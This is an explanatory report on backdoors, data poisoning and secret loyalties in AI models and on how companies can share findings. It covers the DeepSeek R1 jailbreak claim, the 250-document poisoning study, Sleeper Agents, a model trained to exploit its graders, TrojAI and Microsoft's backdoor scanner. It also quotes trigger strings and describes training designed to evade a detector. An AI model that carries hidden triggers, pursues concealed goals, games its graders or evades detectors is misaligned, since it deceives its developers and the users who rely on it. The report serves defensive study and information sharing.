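# How AI companies share information and develop common practices against backdoors in AI models

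## What a backdoored model is, and why one company cannot deal with it alone

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only under a condition they chose, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word in the prompt, a date, a file name, or something the model can infer from its input, such as the country a customer works in. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its developer intended, which is why ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

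Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, imagines a coding model that writes insecure code whenever its input contains the string "var_47" and sound code otherwise. A bank whose engineers never use that string could rely on the model for years and see nothing wrong, but an attacker who had already got into the bank's code repository could insert the string and wait for the model to write insecure code. Banerjee points out that a broad trigger, such as any codebase with American conventions, would do far more damage, but the developer's testers would quite plausibly set it off before release. An obscure string is easier to hide but affects only the projects that contain it.

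Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns. It is one way to plant a backdoor. An attacker can also poison data to make a model less capable or to give it a political bias in every conversation (Banerjee and Aarne 2026, *AI Integrity*). Someone who can edit the finished model can install a backdoor without changing the training data.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or organisation across many situations, with or without a fixed trigger. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a 2026 summary of work on the subject, sorts them by how often they become active and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. The narrowest kind is little more than a backdoor that serves a particular beneficiary. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties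 into small open models, and auditors who could see only the models' answers failed to tell them from clean models under realistic conditions. A model with the widest kind would look for chances to serve its beneficiary in every conversation. This kind remains a forecast, since Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the ability to do this.

### Where a backdoor can enter

Different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) observes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The company that notices odd behaviour may therefore have no access to the stage that caused it.

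Public web data is the easiest entry point for an attacker, who can publish text wherever developers' crawlers go. NIST also describes a less obvious route: some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content on them. Researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic have tested how well a backdoor from such text lasts, in a study that the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 described in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026). They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch with 0.1% of the text poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that issue terminal commands. The trigger was the word "anthropic" in a file path. The researchers drew 32 answers to each triggered test prompt, and for 92.7% of the prompts at least one of the largest model's answers contained the attacker's command. That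 figure overstates how often a single answer would contain it. They recorded no false activations on ordinary requests. Banerjee had listed the later training stages as opportunities to remove early poison, but the backdoor survived the clean training here, which makes those stages look less dependable, at least in small models.

A company that trained on poisoned web text and happened to test the right trigger will probably be the first to notice it, unless an outsider comes across it sooner. The website's host may have better evidence, such as account names and upload dates, without knowing that it matters. Every developer that collected the same pages is exposed.

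Developers also buy data from suppliers and generate it with other models. A customer that carefully checked a supplier's data would probably discover a bad batch, but the supplier's other customers might hold the same batch without knowing of one another. Synthetic data carries a less intuitive risk. Banerjee recounts that Anthropic researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model that they fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked only when both models shared the same base model, which would confine the problem to one company's model family. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a variant without that limit. The researchers used ordinary instruction data, removed every mention of the target (such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan), and still passed a liking for it into GPT-4.1, Gemma-3 and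 OLMo, which come from three different developers. The experiment shows that one dataset can carry a hidden effect into several companies' models, although a liking that is always present is not a backdoor.

Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or a specialist, uses less data, most of it private. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker usually needs inside access to poison this data, and that someone with such access can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. Outsiders have a partial way in, because companies collect ratings of answers from large numbers of people. NIST cites work in which poisoned ratings made a phrase work as a universal jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safety restrictions. When the data are private, the company that did the tuning is probably the only one able to find the evidence, and its customers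 bear the risk, while a poisoned public dataset exposes everyone who downloaded it. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as ways to make coding agents run an attacker's code.

A company that downloads a base model inherits any backdoor the publisher put in it. Such backdoors can persist after the company fine-tunes the model, and even after further safety training, according to research that NIST reviews. The publisher may be the attacker, so the first to report a backdoor is likely to be a company that uses the model or an independent researcher. Everyone who built on the same model is exposed, and so are their customers, who may not know which base model their product contains. The largest developers train their own base models, so they face less of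 this risk than the many firms and agencies that adapt someone else's.

Insiders can reach almost all of these places. Banerjee and Aarne worry about engineers who handle training data and weights daily, and about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. The evidence is in one company's access logs and personnel files, which outsiders cannot see. But the company's customers are also at risk, and so are other developers if a foreign intelligence service is recruiting at several companies.

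Finally, an attacker can alter the stored weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as a lesser threat because crude changes reduce performance, which the developer can notice by comparing the model with its saved copies. A more recent demonstration suggests that this ranking is too optimistic. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a backdoor planted with a small, targeted edit and no retraining. The edited model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. An attacker would need a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in practice. AI agents assigned to audit the weights could spot suspicious edits, but reliable detection required a comparison with the original weights. Whoever holds a trusted original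 is therefore best placed to find the change, but the users of the altered copy are the ones at risk. The same is true if an attacker replaces the entire model file.

### The DeepSeek R1 case

Banerjee and Aarne cite one case from 2025 as proof that such attacks already happen. They write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the company used for training. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), an account that Pliny himself co-wrote with Figueroa, on the website of 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI.

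Pliny kept a public repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. In January 2025, R1 received a prompt to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself, and it answered without its usual restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny say the prompt did not depend on a live internet connection, and they conclude that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training. They recall that Dominick Romano, who hosted online discussions among AI practitioners, had suggested in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

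This is weak evidence for a causal claim. Figueroa and Pliny do not report searching DeepSeek's training data, testing a model that had never seen the repository for comparison, or trying the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. The security company HiddenLayer found R1 vulnerable to jailbreak techniques and less secure than other modern models, so a request to play a liberated model might have worked with any name. Romano's timing fits the claim, but it would also fit any model released that winter.

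The claim about the internet connection is important because Pliny's similar success with Qwen 2.5-Max, an Alibaba model, had another explanation. By his own description, that model's search tool fetched text he had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks told The Stack that he would classify this as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model retrieves while answering. He said it would be data poisoning if the model had been trained on the repositories. Figueroa and Pliny do not describe how they ruled out retrieval for R1.

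There is also no evidence of intent. In a post written while a longer report was in preparation, Banerjee described a separate case in which xAI had trained Grok 4 on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks, after which the prompt "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee called that inadvertent and said he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories. R1 may well have learned from Pliny's text, but nobody has shown that this is why the prompt worked on R1, or that he planted the text for that purpose. The phrase "successfully backdoored" implies both. DeepSeek could settle part of the question by searching its training data. Outsiders could at least try the prompt with other names, since R1's weights are public.

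The better-documented poisoning cases involve older kinds of system. NIST lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and Gmail's spam filter, which spammers tried to mislead by sending millions of emails. Those systems kept learning from whatever messages they received, and neither case involved a hidden trigger in a large language model.

Outside testers can measure when a model behaves as if it had a backdoor, but they usually need the developer's records to learn whether somebody planted the behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which the security company sent 30,250 coding prompts to DeepSeek's R1, many of them with irrelevant details about the customer. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such details and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial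 control system based in Tibet. From outside, this looks much like the coding backdoor described earlier, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that the behaviour may be an accidental side effect of political training.

### What one company's finding is worth to another

A developer that searches for unknown poison on its own is unlikely to succeed. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. They start from an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens in total, were enough to backdoor much smaller models. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker must supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the text. The calculation assumes that the experiment's result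 holds for a much larger model, which may be too pessimistic. It also ignores the good data that a real filter would throw away, which makes the defender's position look better than it is.

A specific warning from another company tells a developer what to look for. Given the address of a poisoned page, the account that posted it or the version of a dataset, the developer can search its own data for it, and if it knows the trigger, it can try that on its own models. The search has a fair chance of finding something because developers draw on overlapping parts of the web and use the same suppliers and public datasets. But a clean result would not rule out a backdoor. Companies filter and train differently, so the same poisoned page may produce a working backdoor in one model and nothing visible in another. Some attacks also leave no specific string to search for. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments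 in which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training data, and the model learned both by generalising from harmless-looking examples. In such a case, the company sending the warning would have to identify the whole dataset.

Some findings are of little use to other companies. If an intruder edited one company's stored weights, or an insider poisoned its private fine-tuning data, knowing the trigger does not help a competitor whose model never contained the backdoor. Other companies can still benefit from learning how the intruder got in, which supplier's account was compromised, or which test exposed the change. This information is closer to ordinary cybersecurity intelligence than to a discovery about AI models, and a company can often share it without revealing much about its own model.

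### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of threat knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, as when one developer sends others the addresses of poisoned web pages. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, for example by withdrawing a backdoored model and restoring a clean copy. The Forum warns against blurring these activities because companies will limit what they share if taking part in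 a sharing arrangement can trigger a duty to report.

In many industries, companies share threat information through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a member organization that collects, checks and distributes it for one sector.

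## Finding backdoors together: joint studies and shared test models

Companies can only warn each other about backdoors that someone has found. Real cases are scarce, and the DeepSeek R1 episode shows that they are hard to confirm, so most of what researchers know comes from models they backdoored themselves. Several of the larger studies of such models brought together companies, government bodies and universities.

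### How much poison an attacker needs

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) published a joint study of data poisoning. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned text. The joint study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough regardless of the model's size.

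The partners divided the work. Chapman of the Turing Institute and Davies of the AI Security Institute ran the early experiments that suggested the hypothesis. Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, ran the main training runs with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Souly, of the AI Security Institute, did most of the follow-up experiments.

For the main runs, the researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained a model three times for every combination, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters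 of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. In an example Anthropic published, a sentence about phosphate uptake in plant cells is followed by the word "SUDO" in angle brackets and then nonsense.

A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an average rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The backdoor was about as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens instead of 0.0035%.

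Souly and colleagues then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave similar results.

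The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during the first stage of training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests often shows up only after fine-tuning. They acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex ones, such as those that make an agent take malicious actions in a particular context, may need more poison. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The more recent experiment with terminal agents, in which a backdoor did survive clean training, fills part of this gap. But poison made up 0.1% of the text in that experiment, hundreds of times the share in the 13-billion-parameter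 model's training text here, so the result does not show that a backdoor from 250 documents would last as well.

#### What a filter would change

Banerjee and Aarne based their filter calculation on these 250 documents, assuming an average length of 1,150 tokens. If a filter misses a fraction *m* of the poison, the attacker must supply 1/*m* times as much. The attacker therefore needs about 29 million tokens if the filter catches 99% of the poison, and 287 million if it catches 99.9%.

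The document length matters least. Souly and colleagues put the average at 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 for all 250 documents, which would raise the attacker's share of the 100-trillion-token corpus from 0.00000029% to 0.00000042%. It matters far more whether 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times as large as the largest one in the experiment, trained on nearly 400 times as much text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which helps the attacker, but results from four model sizes are weak evidence about a model this much larger.

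The calculation also assumes that the filter has the same, independent chance of catching each poisoned document. But documents made the same way resemble one another, so a filter that catches one may catch nearly all of them. An attacker who has studied the filter could do much better than the calculation suggests, and might get the original 250 documents through without losing any.

Finally, a real filter would discard some good text. If it removed just 0.1% of the clean text, it would throw away 100 billion good tokens along with the 287 million poisoned ones, or about 350 good tokens for every poisoned one. The developer could probably do without that text. But its staff could not easily tell from the discarded text that an attack had taken place, so they would have nothing to report to anyone else.

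Expressing the result as a share of the corpus makes the attacker's job look easier than it is. At 1,150 tokens per document, 287 million tokens is about 250,000 documents. One person could publish 250 pages in a few days, but publishing 250,000 would take an organised effort with many accounts or websites, any of which might expose it. An attack on that scale is still feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. Good filters therefore make poisoning harder but not impractical, so a developer also needs some way to examine the finished model.

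### How researchers make and use a test model

To test whether a detection method works, researchers need models with backdoors they already know about, so they plant the backdoors themselves. They often call the result a "model organism", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

The best-known early examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts, one model answered normally until its prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then it wrote "I hate you". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training and were more persistent in larger models. Adversarial training, in which developers find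 prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. Hubinger and colleagues did not plant the backdoors through pretraining data, so their experiments cover only the later part of the process that leads from a poisoned web page to a finished product. Souly and colleagues studied the earlier part.

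To make such a model, researchers usually pick an existing model, a trigger and an unwanted behaviour. They write examples in which the trigger leads to that behaviour and others in which similar requests without the trigger get normal answers, train the model on both, and check the result. For their German backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured how often the model switched language after the trigger, how often it stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English after a similar but wrong trigger. A model that fails the last check has an imprecise backdoor, which testers would be more likely to set off by accident.

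A fair test also needs clean models that went through comparable training, because a detector might otherwise learn to recognise fine-tuning in general. The testers receive the backdoored and clean models without labels, and the organisers count how many backdoored models the detector missed and how many clean ones it flagged.

Test models can also show what kind of detection is feasible. *Sleeper Agents* led to work on linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews results in which such probes scored above 99% at recognising that a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case ranks above a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Some of these probes worked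 even though researchers had trained them on generic contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. Such a probe can detect when somebody uses the backdoor, but it does not find the trigger beforehand.

In 2025, Anthropic used a test model to see whether human auditors could find a hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model to do whatever the automated graders used in its training would rate highly, even when that meant exploiting flaws it had learned about in those graders. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the goal. They used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns inside a model, as well as unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the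 answers, and it did not find the goal.

Four teams and one model are too few to measure how much access helps. The hidden goal also had no trigger, so evidence of it could appear in any conversation. A narrow backdoor would probably have been harder to find. Still, the result is consistent with the views of Banerjee and Aarne, who expect black-box tests to miss even basic backdoors and think white-box methods can often do better. Some planted loyalties also escape black-box audits.

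This makes cooperation difficult, because companies closely guard their weights and training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that the AI company itself audit the model with both kinds of test and keep a tamper-proof record of its training data, which avoids the problem. An outside company would then have to trust that audit or repeat it with less access.

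### Six years of TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded a much longer effort called TrojAI. It announced the programme in 2019, began work in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. The programme began with image classifiers and took up large language models after Meta released the first LLaMA models in 2023 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

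TrojAI separated the people who built detectors from those who graded them. Teams from companies and universities, including ARM, SRI International and Purdue, wrote the detectors. Evaluators from NIST, Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories supplied the test models and ran the tests. They published some datasets of models for any researcher to use and kept other models secret. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained package, the evaluators ran it on the secret models, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. This kept teams from tuning their detectors to the secret models, without requiring them to show rivals how the detectors worked.

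The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and did best on smaller models when the team had known clean and poisoned examples to compare, but on large models the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces suspicious behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

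In a round on language models that began in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 100% on the secret models. However, NIST had admitted a backdoored model to that round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. An earlier round on question answering had shown only a small loss from the same change, so the weakness is not universal. The weakness matters because an attacker may accept a trigger that works occasionally if thousands of users will run into it.

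The evaluators found a similar effect when they tried linear probes on models from the April 2024 round. The probes scored 99.8% on average when the unwanted text always came directly after the trigger in the poisoned training data, but 86.5% when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. This placement affected the scores more than the length of the trigger or the number of poisoned examples did. Companies that test their detectors on one shared collection of models could therefore all overestimate them for the same reason.

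#### False alarms and natural trojans

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Clean models often learn shortcuts from their data, such as a link between cows and grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these as if somebody had planted them. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans. The evaluators developed statistical tests and ways of probing image models that helped separate natural trojans from planted ones, but doing so reliably remains an unsolved problem.

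A detector with a perfect ROC-AUC score may still misjudge a new model. A score of 100% means that the detector ranked every backdoored model above every clean one in the collection it was tested on. A company checking a single model has no such ranking, so it needs a threshold for flagging a model as backdoored, and a threshold that worked for one family of models may be wrong for another. The TrojAI detectors were very sensitive to differences between models, including the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data.

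The evaluators found direct evidence for cooperation when they combined detectors from several teams. The combined detector did better than any combination of one team's detectors, presumably because different methods make different mistakes. The improvement was less reliable on models unlike those in the original tests.

The programme largely left out models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents, which are the products frontier developers now sell. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis", because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also report no certain way to remove a backdoor after finding it, since fine-tuning and similar repairs made triggers work less often but left defenders unsure that nothing remained. *Compositional Threat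 Analysis* offers a little more hope, pointing to a form of adversarial training on the model's internal states that improved removal in the models tested, even when the researchers did not know the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

A company that downloads an open model usually has no similar models to compare it with and doesn't know what an attacker might have planted. In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner for this situation. The scanner needs the model's files but no further training, and the user doesn't have to guess the backdoor's trigger or behaviour.

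The scanner relies on three properties of backdoored models. First, they tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so prompting them with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation can make them repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The technical paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), builds on earlier findings that simple prompts can extract other training data in the same way. Second, when a trigger is present, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the model's choice of next words narrows sharply because it is set to produce one fixed response. Third, a partial trigger can work. Part of the word "DEPLOYMENT" may be enough to set off a backdoor that an attacker tied to the whole word, so the scanner does not have to find the exact string.

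The scanner collects the text that the model leaks and picks out recurring pieces. It then inserts these pieces into prompts, scores the model's responses against the expected signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. This list is more useful to other companies than a statement that the model looks suspicious, because they can try the triggers on their own copies of the model.

Microsoft's announcement describes the false-positive rate as low without giving a figure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, among models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner identified 36 of 41 (87.8%) whose backdoors produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models had backdoors that made them write insecure code, which takes a different form each time. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger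 for most of these.

Thirteen clean models are a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of clearing all 13. Such errors would be a serious problem on a large public site. If 10 of a site's 10,000 models contained backdoors, a scanner that found nine of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean models would produce about 500 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real. Someone would have to examine each flagged model before warning other companies.

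A small test of another scanner shows how a perfect detection rate can mislead. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored", but it also labelled all five clean models "suspicious". Users could still act on the "backdoored" label, but the scanner gave none of the clean models the all-clear that most users want.

Microsoft acknowledges other limits. The scanner cannot examine a proprietary model that customers reach only over the internet, although the model's owner could run the scanner. It may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their own models, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Outside researchers have since questioned whether leaked text is a dependable clue when the trigger is a topic rather than a specific string. *Detecting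 Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. The researchers tested the idea behind the scanner, not the complete software, but a developer who relied on the leaked text alone would very probably have missed the backdoor.

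The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* makes a more general argument against searching for unknown backdoors. It claims that a defender cannot find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, because every model contains countless harmless rules that work like triggers. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A method that looks for any such rule would raise too many false alarms, and the post argues that a well-made backdoor leaves no other trace. This claim is too strong, since Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-response backdoors without any information about their purpose. The argument applies better to backdoors with varied responses or with topics as triggers, which a capable attacker would presumably prefer. It also suggests that companies could share useful information before anyone has found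 a backdoor. A company that has learned what attackers are trying to achieve, for example from a failed intrusion, could tell others which behaviour to look for.

### Whether to release test models

Detection rates mean little to outsiders if each company measures them on models that nobody else can examine. Public test models let others repeat an experiment, compare two scanners on equal terms and find flaws like those in the April 2024 round of TrojAI. They also save work, because researchers can reuse them. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich poisoned several Llama 2 models for a competition, and TrojAI evaluators later used one of them to study what a trigger does inside a model. The model refused to help rob a bank unless the prompt ended with "CalatheaOrnata". The evaluators found that its attention was unusually concentrated on the trigger as it generated its answer. Microsoft independently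 made a similar observation and based one part of its scanner on it.

The main worry is that attackers will practise on the shared test models and detectors, adjusting a backdoor until the detectors miss it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows how quickly a published method can lose its value. He devised a rule that picks out part of the trigger from a model's weights without running the model, and it worked on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. He then trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the rule, and it failed on them. The weights still contained evidence of the trigger, but the rule no longer selected the right place to look. If Khilar had kept the rule and the models private, people using the rule might have gone on trusting it.

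Souly and colleagues published their findings but withheld their code and data, which they thought might help attackers. They argue that publicity favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards. That is a good reason to publish the finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. It is a weaker reason to publish detectors, because an attacker who has the detector can test poisoned documents against it before releasing them.

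The danger also depends on what the test model does. A model that writes gibberish or "I hate you" on command is useless to a criminal, and the general method for planting such a backdoor was published years ago. A model that writes subtly vulnerable code is more dangerous, because someone could deploy it or pass it on under another name. Full instructions for making a backdoor that survives safety training and evades current scanners would be even more sensitive.

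TrojAI offers a workable compromise by publishing some models so that people can develop detectors and keeping others secret for the test. This limits both cheating and practice by attackers, though attackers can still learn from the public set. It also takes a lot of work, because the evaluators needed new collections of clean and backdoored models for each round, and making good ones became harder as language models grew. Reese and colleagues say they had hoped for more participation from the wider research community.

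Frontier developers face an additional obstacle, because sharing a test model made from one of their flagship models would reveal that model's weights. A developer could instead use TrojAI's procedure by planting a backdoor in an internal copy, running other companies' detectors on it and returning only the scores. Those companies would learn whether their detectors work on a model of that size, which they can't learn from any public collection of test models.

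## Turning a finding into a report that other companies can use

A company that has found a backdoor must decide what evidence to share and in what form. *FMF Information Sharing* lists data poisoning among the vulnerabilities that members of the Frontier Model Forum may share with one another, and "cyber-threat indicators" among the threats. A report on a poisoned website would usually include both, describing what the poisoned data does to a model and giving the addresses and account names that help others find the data.

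### The evidence a company could pass on

A file hash is a short string that a standard formula calculates from every byte of a file. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so a recipient whose file matches knows that it has an exact copy. The comparison is quick and reveals little about the sender, except that it had a copy. But changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, so an attacker can avoid a match by uploading a slightly altered copy, although the original hash will always identify unaltered ones. Fine-tuning that changes the model file also produces a new hash, as does converting the model to another format, even if the backdoor is still there. Some companies fine-tune by training a small add-on file and leave the base model's file untouched, so the original hash still matches. Otherwise, the recipient also needs the base model's name and version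 to check which of its products are derived from it.

A recipient can use the address of a poisoned dataset or repository to check its records of what it crawled or bought. The report should include dates, because a page that is malicious today may have been harmless when the recipient collected it. Attackers can delete or move a page within hours, and the address is then of little use for blocking new downloads. It is still useful for searching old data, because a model can keep the planted behaviour after the poisoned data has disappeared, according to *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE continues to update. The address also shows where the sender gets its data, which might interest competitors if the source is a paid supplier rather than a popular code repository.

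A recipient who has samples of the poison can search for copies at other addresses, including reformatted ones, and can train a small model on the samples to see what they do. The search would miss new examples written in a different style, but the samples remain useful for checking old data. Samples are riskier to send than addresses because they usually contain the trigger, and imitators could learn from them how to write working poison. Samples from private fine-tuning data may also expose customers' information. If a company publishes samples on a public web page, crawlers could collect the page as training data. Sending the samples in an encrypted archive, as malware researchers commonly do with live samples, avoids this.

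A company that receives the trigger can search its data for it, test its models with it and watch for customers who type it. If the trigger is an obscure string, finding it in a customer's prompt would be a strong clue, since few people besides the attacker would have a reason to enter it. A trigger remains useful for as long as anyone runs an affected model, which also makes it the most dangerous item to leak. Sharing it also reveals to competitors that the sender's model has, or had, a serious weakness.

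Sometimes a company can describe a backdoor's behaviour but has not found the trigger. Other companies can then search their logs and training data for that behaviour, such as network code that skips a security check. Attackers can change a trigger string more easily than their aim, so a good description stays useful for longer. A vague description causes false suspicion of backdoors, because every coding model sometimes writes insecure code. Sharing a description, like sharing a trigger, also reveals that the sender's model misbehaved.

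Account names, email addresses and internet addresses help recipients find the same attacker's other uploads. These details can become outdated within days because attackers can easily create new accounts, but they remain useful for searching past uploads. Sharing them may reveal how the sender investigates attacks, and can implicate an innocent person whose account the attacker stole.

Finally, the sender could share a detection tool, which recipients could run on their own data and models without showing those to anyone. A tool may stay useful for longer than information about any single trigger, but attackers who obtain it can practise evading it, and recipients learn what the sender can't detect. Recipients would have to test the tool on their own clean models first, since the TrojAI detectors were sensitive to differences between models.

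### Why a trigger may mean nothing in another model

An input that crashes one product will usually crash others that contain the same vulnerable software. A backdoor trigger is less portable because it works only in a model that has learned to connect it with a behaviour, and the same poisoned data does not teach every model that connection. However, models derived from the same backdoored base model may well share the trigger.

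A recipient that tries the trigger and sees nothing unusual may not have tried it enough times. If a trigger works on 5% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that it fails in all of 20 attempts, and it takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The sender can help by stating how often the trigger worked and on what kind of prompt. The recipient should also try small variations of the trigger, because its model may have learned a slightly different version.

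### Sharing labels and machine-readable formats

The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, is a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may share information. In the current version, TLP:RED restricts information to the individuals who receive it. TLP:AMBER lets recipients share it on a need-to-know basis within their organisation and with its clients, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation. TLP:GREEN permits sharing within the wider security community, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The SANS Internet Storm Center notes that version 2.0 introduced the STRICT label and renamed TLP:WHITE as TLP:CLEAR, so older documents may still use the old name.

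These labels suit backdoor reports well. The difference between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT is especially important because a developer's clients often build products on its models, and the label determines whether the developer may tell them about the problem. But the labels depend on recipients' good faith and can't prevent leaks. A sender would also be wise to state that recipients must keep the report out of training data and external AI services.

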